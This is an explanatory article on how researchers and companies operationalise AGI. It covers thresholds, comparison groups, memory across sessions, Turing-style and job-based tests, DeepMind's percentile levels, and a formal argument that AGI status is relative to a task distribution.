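# Operational definitions of AGI and the dispute over their thresholds, including memory across sessions

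## What an operational definition of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad, roughly human-level ability, unlike a program that does only one thing, such as playing chess, however well it does it. People who use the term agree on little else. The disagreement matters because AI companies name AGI as their goal, investors fund work towards it, and some government policies refer to it. Researchers, companies and forecasters have therefore tried to replace the loose phrase with criteria an evaluator could check.

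The researcher Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His criterion was whether the machine could replace people at running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, and he did not require it to be conscious.

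A few years later the AI researcher Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, suggested the same term to Ben Goertzel. Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin and thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Goertzel dates the suggestion to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives 2001.

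At first, the label "AGI" mainly expressed an ambition. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces its popularity to researchers who felt that projects like the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed their field. Such an ambition didn't require a threshold, and the label's defects didn't trouble Goertzel, who wrote that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

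The vagueness began to cause problems once people claimed that AGI had arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig did so in 2023. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its new model, Astra, might mark AGI's arrival or at least its approach. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some older definitions years ago, but by others it still lacks essential faculties. Examining the system more closely cannot settle such a dispute until the parties agree on what counts as AGI.

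### Six choices

An operational definition gives evaluators a procedure for deciding whether a system qualifies. "Fluent in French" becomes operational when it is replaced by "scores at least 80 percent on a named French examination, without a dictionary", because two examiners who follow that rule should reach the same answer. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. A definition must also specify a threshold, a rule for combining results, and what counts as part of the system being tested.

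An operational definition of AGI must first specify the tasks, because a test can't show that a system lacks a skill the test leaves out. Mitchell notes that common definitions dropped physical work after robots kept failing at things like folding laundry, and the term came to cover what a person can do at a computer. Burnell and colleagues start from psychology, dividing cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and ask for tasks that isolate each one.

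The comparison class is the group of people against whom evaluators measure the system. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, reasoning that real situations require knowledge people gain in adulthood and through schooling. Choosing a different group can move the arrival of AGI by years. Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", which handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

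The threshold is the result the system must reach against that group. The difficulty of the test depends on both, so outperforming half of all surgeons at surgery is far harder than outperforming 90 percent of all adults at it.

A definition also has to specify how to combine results. An average lets strength on one task offset weakness on another, but a rule that requires a pass on every task doesn't allow this. Burnell and colleagues plot a profile across the ten faculties instead of giving a single number, and treat a score below the human median on any of them as a significant weakness. They also want an estimate of uncertainty, because a system's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task, and a system near the threshold may pass one day and fail the next.

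An operational definition of AGI has to specify the test conditions, including the time allowed, the number of attempts, the instructions, the budget and the tools. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to be tested under the same conditions. Tools cause the most trouble. For example, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching once the system can consult the internet.

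### The model and the software around it

Understanding the last choice, what exactly is under test, requires knowing how people use a language model, the kind of AI behind current chatbots. Such a model consists largely of weights, numbers that determine how it responds to text. Training sets the weights, and in most deployed models they do not change with use. When a user types a request, software passes the text to the model, which produces its reply one small piece at a time. Each piece is added to the text the model uses to produce the next. All of this must fit in the context window, the most text or other input the model can take into account at once.

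A session is one conversation or run. During a session, the model can use what the user wrote earlier because it is still in the context window. The next session starts with the same weights but none of the earlier conversation, so a model without a separate memory system loses any user preferences it learned. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only in training or in context, and they think a truly adaptive system should also retain what it learns over time.

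Developers can work around this with a harness, the software that sets a model's tools, what it sees and what it keeps between requests. The harness can save notes to a file before a session closes and put them into the context window when the next one opens. *Agent Harness*, a guide for developers, describes files as storage that outlasts a session. If the notes grow too long to fit, the harness can use retrieval to find the passages relevant to the current request and insert only those. The model's weights don't change, but the user still meets a system that recalls Monday's conversation, at least the parts covered by the notes. Whether that counts as memory is one of the main disputes about AGI.

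An evaluator can test the model alone or the model with its harness. The AI company Anthropic tells developers that evaluating "an agent" (a model that acts through tools) means evaluating both together. Burnell and colleagues also favor testing the whole system, because companies often do not disclose how their products work inside, the parts may not separate cleanly, and testing the model alone would provide little information about the product people use. They acknowledge the drawback that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on what someone has built around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

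Their minimum safeguard is to give the human participants the same tools. This works well for calculators but less well for notes. When a test measures memory, the same tools do not create equal conditions, because a person with a notebook also has a memory, while a plain model has only the notebook.

### One system, two verdicts

An invented example shows how much these choices affect the result. Suppose evaluators test one system on five tasks and record the percentage of people it outperforms on each. They first compare it with all adults, running the system both with and without a harness that keeps notes between sessions, and then with professionals skilled in each task.

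| Task | All adults, with notes | All adults, no notes | Professionals, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a report | 90 | 90 | 55 |
| Solving mathematics problems | 95 | 95 | 60 |
| Checking a contract | 85 | 85 | 40 |
| Planning a week's work | 70 | 70 | 35 |
| Following Monday's instructions on Tuesday | 65 | 2 | 45 |
| Average | 81 | 68 | 47 |

One definition might call a system AGI if its average score against all adults is at least 50, with notes allowed. The system scores 81 and qualifies. A second definition might require a score of at least 50 against all adults on every task, with each session starting afresh. The same system scores 2 on the last task and fails, although both definitions sound like "as good as a typical person at a range of mental work".

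That "no" depends on both forbidding notes and requiring a pass on every task. If the evaluators forbid notes but keep the average, the system passes with 68. If they allow notes but require a pass on every task, it also passes, since its lowest score is 65. Allowing notes can therefore change the verdict under one definition but not under another. Other changes reverse the verdict on their own. Under the first definition, comparing the system with professionals instead of all adults lowers its average to 47, and raising the threshold from 50 to 90 also makes it fail.

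### Arbitrary, gameable or invalid

Critics of these definitions tend to make one of three objections. The first is that the threshold is arbitrary because nothing special happens there. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point," and he and other early advocates of AGI expected machines to pass straight through it. This objection is usually correct, since a system that outperforms 51 percent of people hardly differs from one that outperforms 49 percent. But a voting age is arbitrary in the same way and is still useful, because people need some shared line and a nearby one would have worked about as well. The objection is stronger when a contract or a law attaches a large consequence to crossing the threshold, because its position then determines who gains.

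A test is gameable if a system can pass it without having the quality the testers are looking for. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, published by Science News in early 2025, describes brute force as one way this might happen. ARC-AGI, a set of colored-grid puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, allows a limited number of grid configurations, so a model with enough computing power could generate the possible answers and pick the one that fits best. OpenAI's o3 model, which did well on the puzzles, cost about $30 to $3,000 per task, depending on the setting.

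The other is early access to the questions. The same model answered more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions, but OpenAI had funded that benchmark and had access to its data while developing o3. In both cases the model may have had the ability being tested, but the score alone could not establish that. Benchmark designers can often fix these problems by limiting the budget, keeping the questions secret and having outsiders audit the results.

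The third charge is that the test is invalid because it measures something other than what its makers say. Such a test lacks construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing of interest. In the paper's account, researchers begin with a phenomenon, such as multi-step mathematical reasoning, and choose a task to stand for it, such as grade-school word problems. They then choose a metric, such as the share of exactly correct answers, and make a claim about the phenomenon.

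A benchmark score can be a poor guide to the ability it is supposed to measure even when nobody cheats. Questions from a mathematics competition that bans calculators use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on them would not predict performance with larger numbers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) finds that BBQ, a benchmark intended to measure social bias, ranks models by accuracy more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. Its scores may therefore reflect something other than social bias.

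Many language-model benchmarks are published without evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. In a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts found such evidence in only 53.4 percent of the articles. Only 32.4 percent compared results with a human baseline, which any definition of AGI by human level requires.

Exams written for people may also be poor tests of machines. A bar exam works tolerably well for people because someone who passes it can usually do many related things that it does not test, but Mitchell argues in Scientific American that the same score gives no such assurance about a machine. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites a blunter version of the objection from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that lawyers do not spend their days answering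 bar exam questions.

The validity of an operational definition of AGI comes into question once someone draws a conclusion beyond the score, such as that a system that passes the test could do an office worker's job. Hardly anyone proposes a definition of AGI without wanting to infer something of the kind. If nobody did, the definition could not be invalid, because the test would simply be what "AGI" means. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that construct validation is involved when people interpret a test as a measure of some quality that is not "operationally defined".

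### Necessary and sufficient conditions

How serious an objection is also depends on whether the condition it targets is meant to be necessary or sufficient for AGI. A system that fails a necessary condition is not AGI, while one that meets a sufficient condition is AGI, whatever else it lacks. Burnell and colleagues treat matching people in each of their ten faculties as necessary, because a system that lags behind in any one of them does not match the generality of human intelligence. But they do not treat it as sufficient. They write that even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample of people captures the full range of human ability.

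Language may be sufficient for general intelligence in machines without being necessary for intelligence in humans. People who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so humans don't need language for those kinds of thinking. Agüera y Arcas accepts this, as Musser reports, but holds that mastering language is enough for machines, because learning to predict text forces a model to acquire broad knowledge of the world and lets it take an unlimited range of requests. To refute him, a critic would have to produce a machine that has mastered language but is not general, since he doesn't claim that intelligence requires language.

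## Single tests of human performance, from conversation to employment

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "can machines think?" with a game. He thought the question was too vague to answer. In the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing chose conversation because it can cover almost any subject. An interrogator might ask for a poem, a sum or a chess move.

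Turing left much of the procedure open, including who should act as interrogator. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. Some later readers treated that forecast as a pass mark, so that a machine needs to fool only 30 percent of interrogators.

### Passing the Turing test

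Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game as a controlled experiment with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator held two chats side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which witness was human.

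The study mainly tested two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In some games, the experimenters gave the model only minimal instructions, telling it that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. In others, they also gave it the persona of a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included an older model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules.

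The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human. Pure guessing would produce 50.

| System | Student interrogators | Prolific interrogators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 |
| LLaMa, persona | 45 | 65 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 28 | 42 |
| LLaMa, minimal instructions | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 17 | 25 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 |

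Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if interrogators picked it as the human at a rate not significantly below 50 percent. Both models passed with the persona, and interrogators picked GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real person. Interrogators did little better in a repeat with 15-minute conversations, where they picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 percent of games and LLaMa in 56 percent, against 17 percent for ELIZA.

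The result settled little about AGI, largely because of how interrogators questioned and judged the witnesses. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a human, and some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. A model that knows more than most people therefore has to hide its knowledge to pass. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

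Jones and Bergen reject the claim that the models won by tricks alone, because each model had to seem more human than a real person who was also trying to be chosen as the human. This is a fair answer to the charge that the interrogators were merely gullible. It does less to show that the test measures intelligence, because the real person was mostly making small talk too.

### Coffee, a degree and a job

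Other proposals replace conversation with a real-world task. The coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak according to Scientific American, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Goertzel's robot student test requires a machine to enroll at a university, take the same courses as the other students, and earn a degree.

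The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005. To pass, machines would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and evaluators would track progress by the fraction of those jobs machines could do acceptably. Later economic definitions and tests based on paid freelance work develop this idea of measuring partial progress as well as setting a threshold.

Passing the coffee test is neither sufficient nor necessary for general intelligence. A company could train a robot in thousands of kitchens until it made coffee in nearly any home, and the robot might still be unable to change a bed, just as Deep Blue could only play chess. A person with paralysis may be unable to make coffee but still has general intelligence.

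A degree is harder for a narrow system to earn because it takes years and covers many courses. But universities design their exams for people, so, as with bar exams, a machine that passes may lack the related abilities that a student who passes would have. Nilsson's test is the broadest, although a separate specialized program for each job could technically satisfy it. Nilsson wanted to rule that out, and argued for general systems that people could teach to do many different jobs.

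AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists all three tests among many earlier proposals and concludes that none is generally accepted. The AI researcher Toby Walsh goes further, saying in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* that the "general" in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test".

### Lists of tasks

One response is to require the same system to do several very different things. Matthew Barnett (2020) set such requirements in a question for the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A single unified software system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio as well as text, with judges instructed to ask interesting and difficult questions. It must also show expert knowledge in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and have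 the robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

The longer, adversarial conversation is a sensible fix, because few of Jones and Bergen's interrogators asked anything difficult. The other conditions stop a system from qualifying on conversation alone. In October 2025 Metaculus estimated that such a system would arrive in October 2033, and by December 2026 the estimate was 15 April 2030, with about 1,900 forecasters taking part. These estimates are not forecasts of when AI will think as well as people do. Every condition must hold, so the date depends on whichever is met last, which could well be the model car. It also depends on someone running the tests and announcing the result.

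In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a bet about AI progress. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and the bet is on whether AI will be able to do eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it cannot.

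They expect an ordinary adult to manage four of the tasks:

- follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and the characters' motives
- answer similar questions about a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two more require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without citing imaginary cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. The last four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

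Marcus and Brundage tried to rule out success by narrow systems. Ten completely separate systems would not count. Developers may adapt a system to a task but may not build it for that task alone. The suggested budget is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. The judges may also consider how general the successful systems are.

Rules about what counts as one system affect which achievements can be counted together. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that an unreleased model found the proof, while GPT-6 Astra, the model people were then calling AGI, formalized and verified it. Under Barnett's wording, a company could not combine the achievements of two separate models.

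A stronger complaint is that the list excludes nearly everyone. Only six of the ten tasks are within reach of ordinary adults or experts, so a system that completes all six still needs two of the four exceptional ones to pass. Even a lawyer who is also an excellent programmer would fail. One reader commented under the announcement that prize-winning books, screenplays and discoveries were closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

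This would be a fatal objection if passing the list were necessary for general intelligence, because almost no human would pass. Marcus and Brundage agree only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They took the tasks from earlier essays by Marcus about both AGI and parity with leading humans. Seven successes would settle who pays the bet, but would not show that the system lacked general intelligence.

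### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. If it could, Hassabis said in February 2026, "that would be AGI", according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. The test makes more sense as a sufficient condition for AGI than as a necessary one, because Einstein is the only person who has passed it. It also has the advantage that evaluators already know the right answer.

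Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that current language models would fail for a structural reason. They are good at induction, which draws a general rule from many examples, and increasingly good at deduction, which works out what follows from given premises. But Einstein had very little data to generalize from and no premises from which his new axioms followed, so he needed abduction, the invention of a new hypothesis to explain what he observed. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks a modern model could plausibly do the later deductions if given Einstein's assumptions.

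Researchers have begun to build models with historical cutoffs, and Zhang (张, 2026) describes early results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article for China's Science and Technology Daily. One independent researcher trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, an idea close to light quanta, but it mostly imitated the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena. It failed even though the researcher had supplied the elevator thought experiment, an important step in Einstein's route to general relativity.

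Another team trained a model on text from before 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Historical documents are often misdated, and digitization errors mix in later material. A system could therefore pass Hassabis's test because part of the answer had leaked into its training data. A failure is also hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models are trained on, so a model limited to that text may simply be weak.

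Some evidence from outside these experiments counts against Zahavy's pessimism. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas already in the literature. But the AI worked on a problem that Erdős had already stated, whereas Einstein also had to decide what needed explaining.

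### Jobs chosen by surprise

With the tests so far, developers know roughly what to expect. To remove that advantage, the AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). A judge designs a work assignment lasting several days and keeps it secret until the test begins. The candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, has a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. The judge might train the candidate as a call center operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

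Ng argues for keeping the tasks secret because AI companies adjust their models to published questions, at least indirectly, and because any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. A developer who does not know whether the job will be answering calls or reconciling accounts cannot build a system for just one of them. Unpredictability is not enough by itself, though. Interrogators in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the Turing test, could also ask whatever they liked, and Ng recalls that programs fooled them partly by imitating human typing errors. His more important change is to have the judge assess the work, because imitating typing errors does not make the work better.

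One assignment is weak evidence of how a candidate would perform in other jobs, so a convincing verdict would need many assignments and many judges. Ng's test also depends on memory, because a candidate trained on Monday must use that training later in the week. The candidate could keep notes on its computer, but Ng does not specify whether its developer may add a special memory system.

Surprise makes a test harder to repeat. If two judges invent different jobs, a difference between two systems' results may come from the jobs. Even with a fixed procedure, Jones and Bergen found that the choice of judges could change whether a system passed. LLaMa with minimal instructions passed with Prolific workers, at 47 percent, and failed with students, at 26 percent. The students may have done better because they could ask about campus life and other things they shared with the human witness.

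The number of trials also affects whether a system passes. GPT-4.5 with minimal instructions passed among Prolific workers with a 42 percent win rate over 76 games. The same rate over 150 games would have failed because it would be significantly below chance. Evaluators can run hundreds of five-minute chats but would struggle to run that many week-long jobs.

Each comparison would be fairer if skilled people did the same assignment under the same judge, which Ng's design allows. Reusing assignments would make results easier to compare over time, but developers could then prepare for them. Sometimes a test can't be repeated exactly because the model is no longer available. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-5 in their 15-minute games because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.

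## Google DeepMind's levels, which compare AI with percentiles of people

In November 2023, eight researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems by how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks, instead of setting a single pass-or-fail test. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) modeled its scale on the levels of driving automation because those had given people a shared vocabulary for partly self-driving cars. Rival definitions of AGI can also be placed on the same scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived in 2023 fits its lowest level of AGI, while OpenAI's standard, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, is near the top.

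### Six principles and a grid

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. They judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it works. A definition that required consciousness would be unusable because researchers have no agreed test for it. They also do not require a system to work like a brain, since current language models succeed without learning as people do. They require both breadth and quality, which rules out a model that attempts every subject but often gets the answer wrong.

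*Levels of AGI* requires metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking, but not physical skill, though it says physical skill makes a system more general. It counts both knowing when to ask for help and learning new skills as metacognition. It treats the latter as essential because no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance.

A system can qualify before anyone deploys it, because Morris and colleagues don't want the answer to a technical question to depend on legal or social obstacles. If a system could do most of a lawyer's work, it would have that ability even where the law kept it out of court. They also want the test tasks to resemble things people value in real life, including things that are hard to score automatically.

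Morris and colleagues want to judge a system's potential, but they also want benchmarks to approximate performance in actual use, and these aims can conflict. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" for the quality of its pictures, but thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write instructions good enough to get that quality. Measuring performance in actual use therefore brings back some of the practical conditions they meant to exclude by judging potential.

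Google DeepMind's last principle is to describe a path to AGI rather than a single endpoint, so its levels form a grid with performance in the rows and generality in the columns.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing online piecework |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
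| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

The percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill. To grade a system's English writing, for example, evaluators would compare it only with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

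A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may be much better at some. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore called these models "Emerging AGI". They thought the next level, "Competent AGI", best matched what most earlier writers had meant by AGI. Their September 2025 revision of the paper still marked that level "not yet achieved".

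In *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reached the same verdict on models of the GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 generation. Todd considered them superhuman at reading and recalling text, and expert at coding tasks lasting several hours. But he considered them worse than almost all people at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, navigating websites by sight, dealing with someone trying to cheat them, and learning from experience that no longer fit in their context. Newer models have since replaced these.

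The label "competent AGI" now has a second meaning. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) applies it to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using the consultancy's own four-stage scale. A system can reach the first stage while working in a specific domain under close supervision. DeepMind's Level 2 requires much more breadth, so Forrester's verdict does not establish Astra's level on DeepMind's scale.

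### How many tasks are "most"?

Morris and colleagues did not say what share of tasks a system must pass to reach a level. They expected it to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since individual people are also better at some tasks than others and we still call them generally intelligent. They did not propose a list of tasks either, arguing that a benchmark for AGI would have to keep growing as testers added new tasks.

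A system's level can depend on how "most" is defined. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and a system is at the 95th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill on seven of them and at the 30th on the other three. If "most" means more than half, the system is Expert AGI, because it clears the 90th percentile on seven tasks. If "most" means at least 90 percent, the system must meet a level's threshold on nine tasks. It reaches the 50th percentile, the threshold for Competent, on only seven, so it is rated Emerging.

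The comparison group matters as much. Suppose only a fifth of adults have the skill each task requires, and all of them do the task better than any adult without it. A system at percentile *p* among skilled adults then outperforms the unskilled 80 percent and *p* percent of the remaining 20, so its percentile among all adults is 80 + 0.2*p*. The 30th percentile among skilled adults becomes the 86th among all adults, and the 95th becomes the 99th.

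A stricter evaluator might instead compare the system with only the best tenth of skilled adults. At the 95th percentile of skilled adults, the system outperforms half of this group, and at the 30th percentile it outperforms none of them.

| Comparison class | Percentile on seven tasks | Percentile on three tasks | Level if "most" is over half | Level if "most" is at least 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
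| All adults | 99 | 86 | Exceptional | Competent |
| Adults with the skill | 95 | 30 | Expert | Emerging |
| Best tenth of adults with the skill | 50 | 0 | Competent | Emerging |

The same system, with the same answers, can be rated anywhere from Emerging to Exceptional. Its level can also change if the designers divide the work into tasks differently. If they split each of the three weak tasks into three smaller ones, and the system is equally weak at all nine, it passes 7 of 16 tasks. That is less than half, so even under the looser rule it is rated Emerging when compared with skilled adults.

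A percentile also does not show how large the gap is between a system and people. If most skilled adults make no mistakes on an easy task, a system that makes one mistake in a hundred attempts may rank near the bottom. One of Todd's readers raised another problem, which is that an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and better still with mathematical software. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tools the human participants should have, but suggested choosing whatever makes the comparison most realistic. For instance, a self-driving car might be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids.

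Aguilera Briones credits the levels with being explicit about generality and about autonomy, which Morris and colleagues grade on a separate scale because a very capable system may still be used only as a tool. But no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or their benchmarks, and DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI, would have a large say in both. That matters more than the arbitrariness of setting thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, because a company that can decide what "most" means could raise its own model's rating by two levels.

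### Generality in five steps

The grid has six rows for performance but only two columns for generality, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees. They propose five steps above zero:

- **G.1:** one specific task, such as a single game
- **G.2:** a closely related set of tasks, such as board games
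- **G.3:** several domains that call on different cognitive abilities
- **G.4:** the majority of human cognitive domains
- **G.5:** all human cognitive tasks in every domain

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place the Go program AlphaGo at G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car higher, at G.2, because driving combines many related tasks. Both would count as narrow on DeepMind's grid. The extra steps are useful to regulators, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intend, because a fault in a highly specialized system is likely to stay within one sector, whereas a fault in a general one can spread across many.

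The objection holds for the grid but less so for the theory behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, which is already a matter of degree, but they didn't divide that range into steps.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not specify how well a system must perform for a domain to count, which is a weakness of their scale. They put both ChatGPT-3.5 and the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. That is reasonable if the scale measures only breadth, but ChatGPT-3.5 might have ranked lower under a stricter standard of success. Whether a system covers the majority of domains needed for G.4 also depends on how evaluators divide human thought into domains, just as the level in the worked example depended on how the designers divided the tasks.

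### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns this dependence into a formal argument. In Majumdar's definition, an agent *A* is never simply AGI. It is AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution *μ* over those tasks, a performance measure *Π*, and a budget *B* of resources such as computing and time. The distribution gives the chance that each task comes up. The central axiom, breadth, requires that for a task *τ* drawn from *μ*,

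P(*Π*(*τ*, *A*; *B*) ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

The agent must score at least *θ* on a task drawn at random from the distribution *μ*, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, so *δ* is the largest share of tasks it may fail. DeepMind's levels fit this form. For Competent AGI, *θ* is the score of a skilled adult at the 50th percentile, and if "most" tasks means 90 percent of them, *δ* is 0.1. Morris and colleagues specified *θ* but not *δ* or *μ*.

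Eight more axioms require the agent to adapt to new tasks, benefit from earlier ones, combine skills, tolerate small changes to a task, pursue high-level goals, gain from tools, estimate its own chances of success accurately, and respect constraints.

Majumdar's first theorem is that an agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof assumes only that the agent scores higher on one task than on another. Majumdar then compares a distribution containing only the higher-scoring task with one containing only the lower-scoring task, and sets the thresholds between the two scores.

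This argument is valid for breadth but proves less than it may appear to, because nobody would accept a one-task test as a test of generality. The proof also covers the other axioms only briefly. Scoring well on a task does not guarantee that an agent learned from earlier tasks or can judge its own chances of success. But the theorem needs only one example, and it is easy to imagine an agent that also meets those conditions.

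The second theorem shows that a small change to the task distribution can remove an agent's AGI status if the agent fails at least one task in the family. Majumdar builds a new distribution by giving the old one weight 1 − *η* and the failed task weight *η*. The agent then fails at least a share *η* of the time, so it loses its AGI status whenever *η* is larger than *δ*. If the definition allows a 5 percent failure rate, for example, a weight of 6 percent on the failed task is enough.

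Majumdar describes the shift, *η*, as "arbitrarily small", but the proof requires it to exceed the allowed failure rate, *δ*. A smaller shift can be enough if the agent was already close to the limit. Suppose the agent fails a share *f* of the old distribution and never succeeds at the added task. Its new failure rate is (1 − *η*)*f* + *η*, which exceeds *δ* when *η* is greater than (*δ* − *f*)/(1 − *f*). If *δ* is 5 percent and *f* is 4 percent, a shift of just over 1 percent is enough. If the agent never failed under the old distribution, the shift must be more than 5 percent. An arbitrarily small shift is enough only if the agent was exactly at the limit, just as a student who barely passed an exam could fail a slightly harder one.

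The theorem also assumes that an adversary can choose the added task. Ordinary changes in what people ask of a system might add no tasks that it fails, or might even remove some that it does fail.

An agent's lowest average score across all possible distributions of tasks equals its score on its worst task. To count as AGI under every distribution, it would therefore have to do every task in the family well, which no human could do either.

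Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem, a result about computer programs, to conclude that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI for every possible agent, and that an agent cannot certify itself this way either. Evaluators can still estimate one system's success rate by testing it on a sample of tasks, as examiners do with people.

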